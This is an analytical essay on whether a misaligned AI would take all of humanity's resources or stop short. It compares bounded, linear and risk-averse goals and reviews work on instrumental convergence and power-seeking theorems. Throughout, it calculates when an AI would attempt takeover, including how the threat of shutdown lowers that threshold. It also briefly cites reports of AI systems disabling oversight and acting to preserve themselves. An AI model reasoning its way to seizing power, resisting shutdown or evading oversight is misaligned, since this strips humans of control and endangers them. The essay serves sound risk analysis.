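# Would a misaligned AI take everything? Satiable and unbounded goals and how complete a takeover would be

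## What has to be judged, and the terms for judging it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system, or several acting together, gains decisive power over humanity against its will. Most of the concern is about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The usual argument for concern rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as self-preservation and resources like energy, matter, computing power, money and land. If the thesis holds, an AI that came out of training with an odd goal would have a reason to seek power almost regardless of what that goal was.

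Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the argument into six premises. The last two are that power-seeking by misaligned systems permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He put the probability that all six hold by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in a note added in May 2022. Neither of the last two premises requires the AI to take everything or anyone to die. An AI that could take everything might still stop short of doing so, and how much it takes depends a good deal on its goals.

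Suppose two AIs both want paperclips. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits the paperclip-making AI, a stock example of an agent with an arbitrary goal, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One of the two AIs, the linear AI, values every further paperclip exactly as much as the one before. The other, the million-clip AI, wants only a million. At about a gram each, a million clips would take a tonne of steel, which an ordinary supplier could deliver. The linear AI has a use for all the iron in the Earth, and then for the asteroids. If each were offered the planet at no risk, the linear AI would take it, but the million-clip AI would have no obvious reason to. Few real cases would be this clear. The million-clip AI might be unable to get its clips without a fight, or it might be unsure whether it had counted correctly.

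### Four degrees of completeness

Writers often use one term for quite different outcomes. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) uses "AGI takeover catastrophe" (AGI being artificial general intelligence) to cover humanity's loss of control over its future, the loss of people's capacity to lead flourishing lives, and human extinction. A goal can make loss of control likely without making extinction likely, so a finer scale is useful.

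| Outcome | Who holds decisive power | What humans keep |
|---|---|---|
| The AI holds a share without takeover | Humans | The government of the world, less the AI's share of its resources |
| Takeover with humans governing some territory | The AI | Rule over one part, no say over the rest |
| Takeover with humans alive but powerless | The AI | Their lives, in comfort or in misery |
| Extinction | The AI | Nothing |

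Whether an AI has gained a share or taken over depends on whether humans consented. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written by Ryan Greenblatt for the AI safety group Redwood Research, does not count power that AIs acquire through payment or trade with humans as takeover, so long as the AIs largely keep their side of the deals. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a much stronger AI that chooses between trading with humans and stealing from them. It argues that even if the AI is misaligned and acquisitive, whether catastrophe follows depends on the incentives the AI faces. The distinction between a share and a takeover is less clear if an AI lawfully earns nearly all the world's wealth, because it would then have decisive power without having seized anything. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* thinks such an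 outcome would be much better than a violent takeover and not very bad in itself. On the definition above, it would be a takeover only if it went against humanity's will, which might be hard to establish afterwards.

Humans could keep territory and still lose their influence over the future. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three things that could happen to humans: *domination*, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over them; *incapacitation*, in which they lose the capacity to build flourishing lives; and *disenfranchisement*, in which humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilisation. He then imagines humans controlling most of the Earth's resources while AI systems hold the rest of the Milky Way and build a galaxy-wide civilisation there. People on this Earth may live well and run their own affairs, so they need not be dominated or incapacitated,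 but they have no say in nearly everything that happens from then on. Bales concedes that some would refuse to call this disempowerment.

He gives two ways his example might come about. The AI systems might have some minimal concern for humans, or humans might have weapons so destructive, and so safe from a first strike, that the Earth is not worth fighting for. In the second case the AI's goal could still be unbounded, so the fact that humans keep some territory is weak evidence about how satiable the AI is.

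Holding territory may also give people less power than it appears to. Bales observes that an AI that feared human interference might only need to restrict access to a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. People would then govern everything on their land except the only technologies that could threaten the arrangement.

Humans who are alive but powerless could live in very different conditions. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that humanity will survive with a tiny part of the resources it might have had, and with quality of life limited only by those resources. Greenblatt describes a much grimmer case, in which an AI boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere but keeps humans alive in a shelter. Both cases fall in the third row of the table if the humans govern nothing. The comfortable one moves up a row if they govern a patch of land.

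The claim that a takeover would cause extinction needs its own argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people live all over the planet in very different circumstances, and that some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. An argument for extinction therefore has to show why intervention, biological survival, adaptation and preservation would all fail. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing literal extinction. In the other cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings the expected toll to roughly half of those now living. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, so the numbers deserve little weight. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin instead expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, because humans would fight back rather than let an industrial boom kill them incidentally.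 Even if he is right, the death toll doesn't determine how complete a takeover is, because one that kills few people could leave the survivors governing a continent or nothing at all.

### Three shapes a goal can have

To work out which of these outcomes a goal would lead to, we need a way to represent how much additional resources are worth to the agent. The standard tool is a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers the option with the highest probability-weighted average, called its expected utility. Maximizing expected utility restricts how the agent chooses but not what its goal is, since, as Tarsney notes, it is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.

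An agent can have a utility function over resources without caring about them for their own sake. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, makes this point with AIs that ultimately value following instructions, acquiring knowledge or making paperclips. The function describes how well an AI can achieve its goal with a given amount of resources. If steel always turns into paperclips at the same rate, the AI's utility function over steel has the same shape as its utility function over paperclips. If steel gets harder to reach as the easy deposits run out, even an AI whose utility is linear in paperclips values each further unit of effort or money a little less.

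Write w for the amount of resources. Three shapes do most of the work.

- Linear: u(w) = w. Twice the resources are worth exactly twice as much, without limit.
- Bounded, with a cap M: u(w) = min(w, M). Value rises in a straight line to M and then stops. The million-clip AI is of this kind, with M at a million clips' worth of steel.
- Concave: each further unit adds less than the last. The example that matters most here is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where α is a positive number that sets how quickly the value of more falls away.

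With α = 0.01 and w in dollars, the first $100 raises the CARA function from 0 to 0.632. The next $100 adds 0.233, and the $100 after that adds only 0.086. The total approaches 1 but never reaches it, so this function is bounded as well as concave. Some concave functions are unbounded, such as the square root of w.

Bounded and satiable goals also differ. A goal is satiable if a limited amount of resources fulfils it entirely or almost entirely, whereas a bounded goal only has to have a maximum, which can be extremely high. An AI that wanted 10^30 paperclips would have a bounded goal, but at a gram each they would require the mass of more than 160 Earths, so for people on Earth its goal might as well be linear.

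Forethought illustrates attitudes to risk with a choice between $40 for sure and a 50% chance of $100, otherwise nothing. Here is how an agent with each of the three shapes would choose, assuming each starts with no money and the bounded agent's cap is $50.

| Agent | Value of $40 for sure | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | Gamble |
| Bounded, M = $50 | 40 | 0.5 × 50 = 25 | $40 |
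| CARA, α = 0.01 | 1 − e^(−0.4) = 0.330 | 0.5 × (1 − e^(−1)) = 0.316 | $40 |

The bounded agent's choice depends on its cap, M. If M is $80, the two options tie. Above $80 the agent gambles, and from $100 upwards it does so exactly as the linear agent does. Below its cap it is as indifferent to risk as the linear agent, so an AI that wants only a limited amount isn't necessarily cautious.

The CARA agent is cautious at every scale, but it only narrowly prefers the sure $40 here, since its certainty equivalent for the gamble (the sure amount it finds exactly as good) is about $38. If α were below about 0.0082 instead of 0.01, it would gamble too. Its choice does not change as it gets richer, because existing wealth multiplies the utility differences on both sides by the same factor, which cancels. An agent with a square-root utility function takes the $40 when it has nothing and the gamble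 when it has $1,000 (expected utility 32.39 against 32.25). CARA's independence from wealth is one reason Forethought prefers it for an AI that might accumulate a great deal.

### The choice to attempt a takeover

The same arithmetic applies with the world as the prize. Let p be the AI's own estimate of its chance of success. It attempts takeover if

p·U(success) + (1 − p)·U(failure) > U(what it gets by not trying).

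Carlsmith, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, sets up a comparison of this kind between an AI's best "rogue" option and its best non-rogue one. He adds that the AI may dislike what it has to do on the way, such as lying or killing, and that this counts against the plan even if the end state is attractive. The formula leaves this out unless U(success) is read to include the means as well as the outcome. His example is an employee deciding whether to hack her company's payment system. Her decision depends on how much she could steal and her odds of getting away with it, but also on her scruples, her fear of being caught and how much she likes her job.

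As long as success beats failure, the inequality rearranges into a threshold for p:

p > [U(not trying) − U(failure)] / [U(success) − U(failure)].

Suppose humans allow each of the two paperclip AIs 500,000 clips, a successful takeover would yield a billion, and a failed one would yield none. The linear AI attempts takeover if its chance of success is above 0.05%. The million-clip AI does so only above 50%, since it values a billion clips no more than a million. If the allowance doubles, the linear AI's threshold rises only to 0.1%, while the million-clip AI's reaches 100% and it never tries. The amounts are only illustrative, but they show how much the decision depends on the right-hand side of the inequality. Forethought argues that an AI that started making paperclips under human control would quickly face modification or shutdown. Not trying is then worth about as much as failing, so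 the threshold drops towards zero and even the million-clip AI has little to lose by rebelling. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model where humans may shut the AI down. In that model, a misaligned agent has a strong incentive to remove human control first if it is patient enough or faces a large enough risk of shutdown.

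At the other extreme, p is close to 1. Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that the classic case for AI risk leans heavily on this assumption, because it imagines an AI so capable that it can take over easily and by many routes. The AI can then ignore the outcome of failure, and any advantage from having taken over, relative to its best alternative, is enough to favor trying. If p is well below 1, one has to know how bad failure is for the AI and how much it gains from winning.

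None of this arithmetic describes a real AI exactly. Forethought acknowledges that finding the option with the highest expected utility is in general computationally intractable, so a real system can at best approximate it, and that real preferences may be messy and depend on context. Tarsney calls expected-utility maximisation a substantive assumption and doubts the argument that optimisation must produce agents that fit it. Carlsmith tried to avoid such models altogether in his 2021 report. The shapes are still useful idealisations, but a system with a loose tendency to prefer safe, modest gains may behave like the CARA agent in many cases and differently in some important ones.

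The inequality also determines only whether an AI tries to take over. To judge how much it would take if it won, it is best to ask first whether its goal gains from more resources at all. An AI that aims only to advise on one share trade within the next minute, an example Bales uses, gains almost nothing from a second planet. If the goal does gain, the second question is where the gain stops. A limit on the number of paperclips an AI wants may not limit everything it wants for the sake of those paperclips. The third question is how far ahead the AI looks. Distant resources arrive late, so they may hardly matter under time discounting, which counts a benefit for less the later it comes. The fourth is the AI's attitude to risk, which determines what guaranteed share it would accept instead of a gamble. The last is how much the AI would lose by sparing humans, the only one of these considerations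 that still matters once an AI has won and has a use for everything.

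## Testing whether a goal calls for ever more resources

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that one mostly doesn't need to know a sufficiently capable AI's goal to tell whether it gains from more resources, because more resources help with nearly every goal. He builds on two 2008 papers by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would preserve themselves, protect their goals and gather resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "basic AI drives" and expected them in any system whose designers did not explicitly counteract them. For example, a system that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips will avoid its own destruction, because it predicts fewer paperclips if it were destroyed. It will also gather resources, because they help it make more paperclips.

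Bostrom avoids the word "drive", which suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He points out that hardly anyone has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet most people do it because not doing it would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

### The argument for unlimited acquisition

The first of the four premises in Bostrom's version is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. If that is right, we can't count on a very intelligent AI losing interest in acquiring resources as it becomes wiser.

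The second premise is that resources are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom considers the objection that people pile up wealth largely for comfort and status, so an AI with no society to impress might stop at a modest level. He replies that resources become more valuable as technology increases what one can do with them. An agent that can turn matter and energy into almost anything will find some use for them. Extra computing power would let it think faster and for longer, and extra matter could go into backups and defences.

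The third premise concerns the resources needed for expansion. A von Neumann probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever material it finds. An AI that could make one could colonise much of the observable universe with a single successful launch, so expansion would be worthwhile even if each new star system added very little. Bostrom imagines an AI that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It would still have a reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos, since it could use the surplus to compute better ways of running the planet and to build stronger defences around it. The benefit of further expansion would fall steeply, but the resources needed for it would also keep falling.

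The last premise is that a sufficiently intelligent agent will notice these reasons and act on them. Bostrom concludes that an extremely wide range of goals would lead an AI without serious rivals to seek unlimited resources. In many situations, such an AI would also have reason to eliminate threats to itself. He adds that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

He qualifies this conclusion. For an agent without the technology to expand easily, acquiring more resources may not be worth the effort. An agent that arrives after its competitors have claimed everything may have nowhere to expand. He also says that uncertainty about whether other superintelligent agents exist complicates the argument in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

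The third premise has a further limit, which matters more for the fate of humans. Its claim that expansion would take very few resources applies only to empty space, because Bostrom assumes that the universe beyond the Earth is uninhabited. He offers no comparable estimate for taking the Earth from people who would resist. An AI could accept his whole argument about probes and still find the Earth harder to take than any other planet.

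### Some resources, more resources, all resources

Three claims about resources are easy to confuse. To separate them, let V(w) be the best result an agent can get, by its own standards, with an amount of resources w.

- Some resources help: V(w) is higher than V(0) for some amount w.
- More always helps: V(w) keeps rising, however much the agent already has.
- Taking everything is worth what it costs: the difference between V(everything) and V(what the agent would have otherwise) is greater than the cost of the taking. The cost includes effort, the risk of failure and anything the agent minds doing on the way.

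The million-clip AI needs its tonne of steel, but a second tonne seems to add nothing. The CARA agent always gains from more resources, but it can still have no reason to take everything. Suppose it has α = 0.01 and already holds $1,000. It then has 1 − e^(−10), or about 99.995%, of the utility it could ever have. It would not try to take all the wealth in the world if the attempt carried more than a 1 in 22,000 chance of leaving it with nothing.

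Omohundro's reasoning makes it very plausible that some resources help with nearly any goal. Bostrom uses the example of the home planet to try to show that more resources always help, even for a goal confined to one place. His further conclusion that an AI would take everything depends on the assumption that acquiring more would use up close to nothing.

### A model of an agent that strips what it doesn't value

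Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) set out to give these arguments a mathematical form in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model divides the universe into a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region. Some actions require resources and some produce them. The agent can use resources from one region in another, which is the only way regions affect each other. The agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores, and follows whichever strategy leads to the highest total.

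Two definitions do most of the work. An agent is *indifferent* to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same score. A *cheap lunch* is a course of action within a region that returns all the resources it uses and at some point yields new ones, in the way that solar panels eventually pay back the energy it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about cheap lunches:

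1. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.
2. If the extracted resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.
3. The same holds for an agent that does care about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

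The proofs are short, and the authors say the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The main idea is that extra resources never hurt, since the agent can leave them unused. If they would help anywhere, a strategy that passes them up can't be the best one.

A toy world called the Bit Universe illustrates this. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and permanently ruins the bit, turning it into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its aim is to have as many 1s as possible at the end, though 1s in some regions may count for more than those in others.

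Suppose that there are only two regions, with four bits each. The agent's own region reads 0000, and each 1 there is worth one point to it. The humans' region reads 1010, which happens to be how they like it. Using only its own region, the agent can burn two bits and spend the energy on turning the other two into 1s, which earns two points. If it burns all four of the humans' bits instead, it can turn all four of its own into 1s and earn four points. An agent that is indifferent to the humans' region will therefore burn all of it. If it cares about the region, the outcome depends on how much a 1 there is worth to it:

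| Points for a 1 in the humans' region | What the agent does there | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 | Burns all four bits | XXXX |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Burns the 0s and keeps the 1s | 1X1X |
| More than 1 | Turns the 0s into 1s | 1111 |

The humans' pattern never survives. Even an agent that cares a great deal about the humans' region remakes it, because the agent wants 1s there and the humans want 1010. The pattern would be safe only if the agent scored 1010 above every other pattern by a wide enough margin. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore conclude that some concern for the place where humans live would not be enough to protect what humans value about it.

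They use the model to answer several more optimistic writers, including Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, who had argued that powerful AI systems would behave ethically because cooperation and trade are also useful for almost any goal. In the model, this holds only as long as the agent gains more from trade than from force. Suppose the humans in the example offered the agent three units of energy to leave their region alone. An indifferent agent would refuse, because burning the region yields four. If the humans could resist well enough that burning it used up three units, the agent would gain only one by force and would take the offer. The authors think trade would stop being the better option once the machine was much more powerful than the human race as a whole.

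Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent can take the plentiful resources elsewhere and the Earth's as well. To show that it would spare the Earth, one has to show that stripping the planet would use up more resources than it yields. They doubt that it would, because each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter.

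How far the model supports the larger argument depends especially on the second theorem's condition that extra resources let the agent do better elsewhere. Suppose the agent in the example wanted only two 1s in its own region. It could get them without the humans' bits, so burning those bits would gain it nothing. The first theorem would still apply, but it implies only that burning the bits is among the optimal strategies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't specify which of several equally good strategies their agent picks. Any small disadvantage to taking the bits, or any slight regard for the humans, would then be enough to protect them. However, a real agent might never regard such a goal as finished.

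The model also leaves out chance. The agent knows exactly what each action will do, so it never has to consider the risk of losing a war. A cheap lunch, by definition, returns the resources it uses. The model therefore gives good support to the claim that an agent with a use for more resources will take them when doing so is certain to return what it uses. But the model assumes this return, and whether a takeover would provide it is much of what one would want to know. The authors acknowledge other simplifications, including that a perfect maximizer would have to be more or less omniscient and that the model handles other powerful agents only crudely.

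### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the best-known results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their agent moves around a finite set of states, receives a reward in each one, and values later rewards less. Thorstad (2026) explains the results with one of their examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The agent can enter a room on its left, enter a room on its right, or shut down, and it can't undo the choice. In either room, the agent can move between several states, with slightly more freedom in the room on the right. Shutdown is a single state.

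Turner and colleagues count an agent as more powerful the better it could do, on average, across the rewards it might turn out to have. Formally, the power of a state s is

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for a more patient agent. V* is the total discounted reward from behaving optimally from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over the possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

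According to their first theorem, one state offers at least as much power as another for most reward functions if everything an agent could do from the second has a counterpart, after some relabelling of states, among the things it could do from the first. According to the second theorem, if two actions lead into separate regions, the one that leads to the larger region is optimal at least as often, again for most reward functions. In the example, going right therefore tends to beat going left, and either tends to beat shutting down. Both theorems hold at any discount factor.

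"Most" here means most of the ways of shuffling any given set of rewards among the states. Suppose a very patient agent could settle permanently in any one of four states, one of which is shutdown, and that the other three lie behind a door. Four different rewards can be distributed among these states in 24 ways. In 18 of them the highest reward lies behind the door, so the agent goes through it. If there were a million states behind the door, the agent would go through under nearly every shuffle. The proof only counts shuffles and does not address which rewards a real developer would choose or which goals a real system would learn.

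So the theorems show that, for most reward functions, it helps to keep options open, and that shutdown usually closes them. This is close to the claim that some resources help. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they don't prove this. They also don't show that an agent would need to disempower humanity to keep its options open. Thorstad notes that an agent that wanted to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea would seek power in their sense too.

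### From what would help to what an AI would do

Thorstad's main objection applies to the informal argument as much as to the theorems. He finds two claims in Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence. The first is that certain things, such as resources, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. The second claim doesn't automatically follow from the first, because agents usually care about several things at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

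He argues that even if most agents would pursue power, it wouldn't follow that they would pursue enough of it to cause a catastrophe. The argument for AI risk needs a further claim, which he calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*. It says that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank to get it, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily obliterate its competitors, because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

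One could reply that people refrain from robbing banks because of scruples that an AI might not have. The orthogonality thesis gives us no reason to expect an AI to have them. Tarsney suggests that, if we know nothing about an AI's preferences, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power for its own sake than to like it. But we would usually know something about the preferences of a system that people had trained, and Thorstad thinks we would know quite a lot. He accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, since even valuing green tea slightly too much would count, but he asks why we should expect misalignment severe enough to make human disempowerment acceptable to the AI.

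The usual answer is that training does not reliably instil the intended goals. In one of the standard examples Thorstad discusses, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys for their own sake. He replies that these were simple systems, and that a language model trained on most of human knowledge would know better. To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up the research. It refused and explained why.

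That exchange is weak evidence. It shows that the model can state the moral objection, but the model had nothing at stake when it refused in conversation, and the concern is about what a system would do when a great deal depended on the choice. *Misalignment or misuse?* lists reports of AI systems trying to disable oversight and acting to preserve themselves, although it leaves open how far a model's written reasoning reflects what it is computing. None of these cases is nearly as severe as Thorstad asks for. He seems right that the argument has a gap, but the gap leaves us uncertain about AI motives and doesn't give us much reason to trust them.

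How much protection a scruple provides also depends on whether the AI's goal is linear or limited. Thorstad uses *rapid swamping* for a kind of severe misalignment in which an AI values some achievable goal so highly that it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. Suppose that an AI minds disempowering humanity as much as it would mind losing a trillion paperclips. This would barely affect a linear AI's decision, because the Earth's iron would make more than 10^27 paperclips. But if an AI wants only a million clips and humans already allow it half a million, a takeover could add at most another half a million, so the same scruple would easily stop it. Thorstad's bank robber is closer to the second case, as most people have no use for a bank's entire reserves, let alone the world's.

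A linear goal doesn't always overwhelm other concerns. An AI might refuse to harm people no matter what it would gain, or its concern for them might grow with the stakes. But a fixed amount of concern protects humans much better if the AI's other wants are easy to satisfy.

### What the theorems leave out

In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) examines what the formal results add. He finds the Benson-Tilsen and Soares model unsurprising where it applies, since he agrees that an agent that doesn't care about humans won't treat them well. Their third theorem, on agents that do care, seems to him to restate the familiar philosophical problem of when it is right to take from one group to benefit another. Philosophers have proposed many ways of ruling out the worst cases, including fixed moral constraints, risk aversion and bounded utilities, and a superintelligent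 agent could presumably adopt these too.

Thorstad calls this the *wise fool problem*. The models assume agents that are wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand or respond to the reasons against doing so. A defender of the models could reply that such an agent would understand those reasons but not care about them. Thorstad accepts that this is possible but thinks it needs an argument.

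Thorstad also objects that the theorems leave out the designers. The Bit Universe takes the weight on the humans' region as given, and he says designers could easily make it large. The example with two regions shows why a large weight wouldn't be enough. When a 1 in the humans' region is worth more than a point to the agent, the agent spends its own resources to turn the region from 1010 into 1111. Thorstad observes that moving resources into the humans' region isn't obviously bad. Whether it is bad depends on whether the agent values the region in something like the way its inhabitants do, which is much harder to arrange than a large weight.

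How well one of Thorstad's proposed remedies works depends on the AI's goal. An agent could estimate the probability that humans would judge an act morally non-catastrophic, and multiply the act's value by that probability or its square. Suppose the AI estimates this probability at one in a thousand for a takeover that would yield 10^27 paperclips. For the linear AI, the discounted value is 10^24 clips, or 10^21 with the square, both far more than the half a million it could get peacefully. The million-clip AI values the same takeover at a thousand clips, or one with the square, and would therefore keep to the peaceful option. Thorstad's other version, in which the agent ignores any act whose probability falls below a threshold, would stop both AIs, provided that the estimates were honest and accurate.

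His best argument against Turner and colleagues is a thought experiment called *Dreamland*. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If that prediction is sound, we have an easy way to keep AI systems harmless. If it is unsound because a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to what an agent will do, and being only one state might not make shutdown less attractive.

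A defender of the theorems could say that two states should count separately only if some plausible goal distinguishes between them, and that the outside world contains many more things worth wanting than a room full of sheep does. That seems reasonable, but it requires judging which goals are plausible, which the theorems were meant to avoid.

Thorstad makes the same point about people. He values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, most ways of shuffling his values among them would favour a crime. This doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his values didn't come from a random shuffle. In later work, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli offer a partial answer, speculating that different reward settings in training would instil different internal goals, so that most settings would produce agents that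 seek power. Even if they are right about most settings, developers don't choose settings at random, so the argument still needs a reason to think that careful choice would fail.

### When power-seeking can be predicted

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests convergence under conditions that ought to favour it. He assumes that an agent's desires are chosen at random and asks which choices instrumental rationality would then make more likely. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, another towards preserving one's current desires and, according to Thorstad, a third towards keeping options open. None of these is a bias towards pursuing power over others. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes that rational agents must preserve their goals, though its argument isn't about resources.

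Gallow also doubts that keeping options open would lead an AI to disempower humans. As Thorstad reports the argument, disempowering people could close off options by leaving the AI with fewer agents to interact with. A bias towards having options is also different from a bias towards making those options as secure as possible. *Misalignment or misuse?* replies that Gallow mostly considers single choices, whereas dangerous behaviour would involve sequences of choices, with early moves that make later ones possible. The bias against chance may also matter more than it appears to. People who can interfere with an AI's plans create uncertainty for it, so it might try to control them to leave less to chance, though it could often reduce the same uncertainty by keeping its agreements.

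Tarsney makes the most careful positive case, using a framework that covers sequences of choices. He imagines a *random agent*, which maximizes expected utility and has a utility function drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance and gives every pattern of preferences some chance, except complete indifference. He defines power as the range of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes, that the agent can bring about. If one option makes available every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option extends the range in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it, even at a small enough risk of a bad outcome. Tarsney suggests that an all-purpose resource such as money or computing power could extend the range in this way, but he says the connection involves a good deal of idealisation.

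Most real choices don't fit either description, since they open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of options by power can cover every case and still predict what a random agent will do. An example with four outcomes illustrates the proof. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves equal chances of the other three. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless gets an expected utility of 1 from A, by ruling out the bad one, and only 5/6 from B. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and three worthless gets 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B. Which option offers "more power" therefore depends on how easy the agent is to please.

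Tarsney's easy-to-please agent does not quite have a satiable goal, but like an agent that does, it mainly wants to avoid a few bad outcomes. An AI that already has nearly everything it wants would value protection, such as a guarantee that humans won't shut it down, much more than the ability to reach some rare and extravagant result.

The main exception to Tarsney's doubts is an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. No expected-utility maximizer could be in a better position, so differences between kinds of power stop mattering. He argues that most agents would find such power tempting unless the alternative is already very desirable or seeking power would mean sacrificing a lot of what they value. For a linear AI, even a generous share of the Earth falls far short of what absolute power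 would bring. An AI that is almost satisfied by a small share already has a very desirable alternative, so his argument doesn't imply that it would be tempted. He adds that in a world of many competing agents, where none can expect anything close to absolute power, instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what AI systems will do.

Tarsney also distinguishes gaining power from taking it from others. If a group of friends order a pizza together and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, then each has complete power over the toppings and nobody has lost any. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another. Humans would probably be in that position with a misaligned AI that has a use for the whole planet, but they needn't be with an AI that wants something they would readily give it. Tarsney leaves open when disempowering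 others would itself be a convergent goal, which is arguably the question that matters most for what humans would keep.

He thinks the most interesting thing to calculate would be how likely a random agent is to give up a lot for a limited chance at power, but he doesn't put a number on it. Someone worried about catastrophe may not need one, since, as he says, even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about. That would be a reason for caution, but we still wouldn't know how much such an agent would take.

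### Whether extreme power adds enough

Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that discussions of convergence need a proper account of what it means to promote a goal. As *Misalignment or misuse?* summarises his argument, an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. Great power would therefore have to be more useful to an AI than moderate power, and Sharadin thinks it generally isn't. Seizing power also has drawbacks, and an AI might do better to work on its goal directly.

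This objection is that benefiting from some resources doesn't imply benefiting from all of them. A company that wants to sell more bicycles benefits from owning a factory, but it wouldn't necessarily benefit from owning the police. Its managers would probably learn more about selling bicycles by talking to customers.

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung give three reasons an AI might disempower humanity. The first is that an AI sufficiently superior to us would gain a great deal by doing so and lose little. The second is that even an AI with a better way to reach its goals could pursue both methods if it could do many things at once, just as people drink water to stay alive and also look after their health in other ways. The third is that developers have strong incentives to build AI systems with *open-ended* goals, which have no limits in time or space.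 Maximizing pleasure is an open-ended goal, unlike having fun tonight. For many open-ended goals, extreme power would be much more useful than moderate power.

The point about doing many things at once is the weakest of the three. It shows that an AI could seek power alongside its main work, but the AI would do so only if the added benefits outweighed the added downsides, and Sharadin's question was whether they do. A person who drinks water can also exercise without risking a war, but an AI that seeks power might risk one. The claim that takeover would take little effort or risk is stronger, but it follows largely from the assumption that the AI has the capacity to dominate humanity. If the AI had only a moderate chance of success, the argument would have to include the risk of losing whatever it already had.

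The reply about open-ended goals matters most, and it also shows the limit of the argument. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that AI systems with closed-ended goals, or with no consistent goal to maximize, may be less drawn to extreme power than people sometimes assume, although they want to see this tested in complex environments. If developers mostly build systems to complete particular tasks within a budget and a deadline, the case for total takeover is much weaker. It would be somewhat stronger if those systems turned out to have open-ended aims their developers hadn't intended, or if making almost certain that a limited task was completed took more resources than just completing it.

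## Checking a bounded goal for demands that remain

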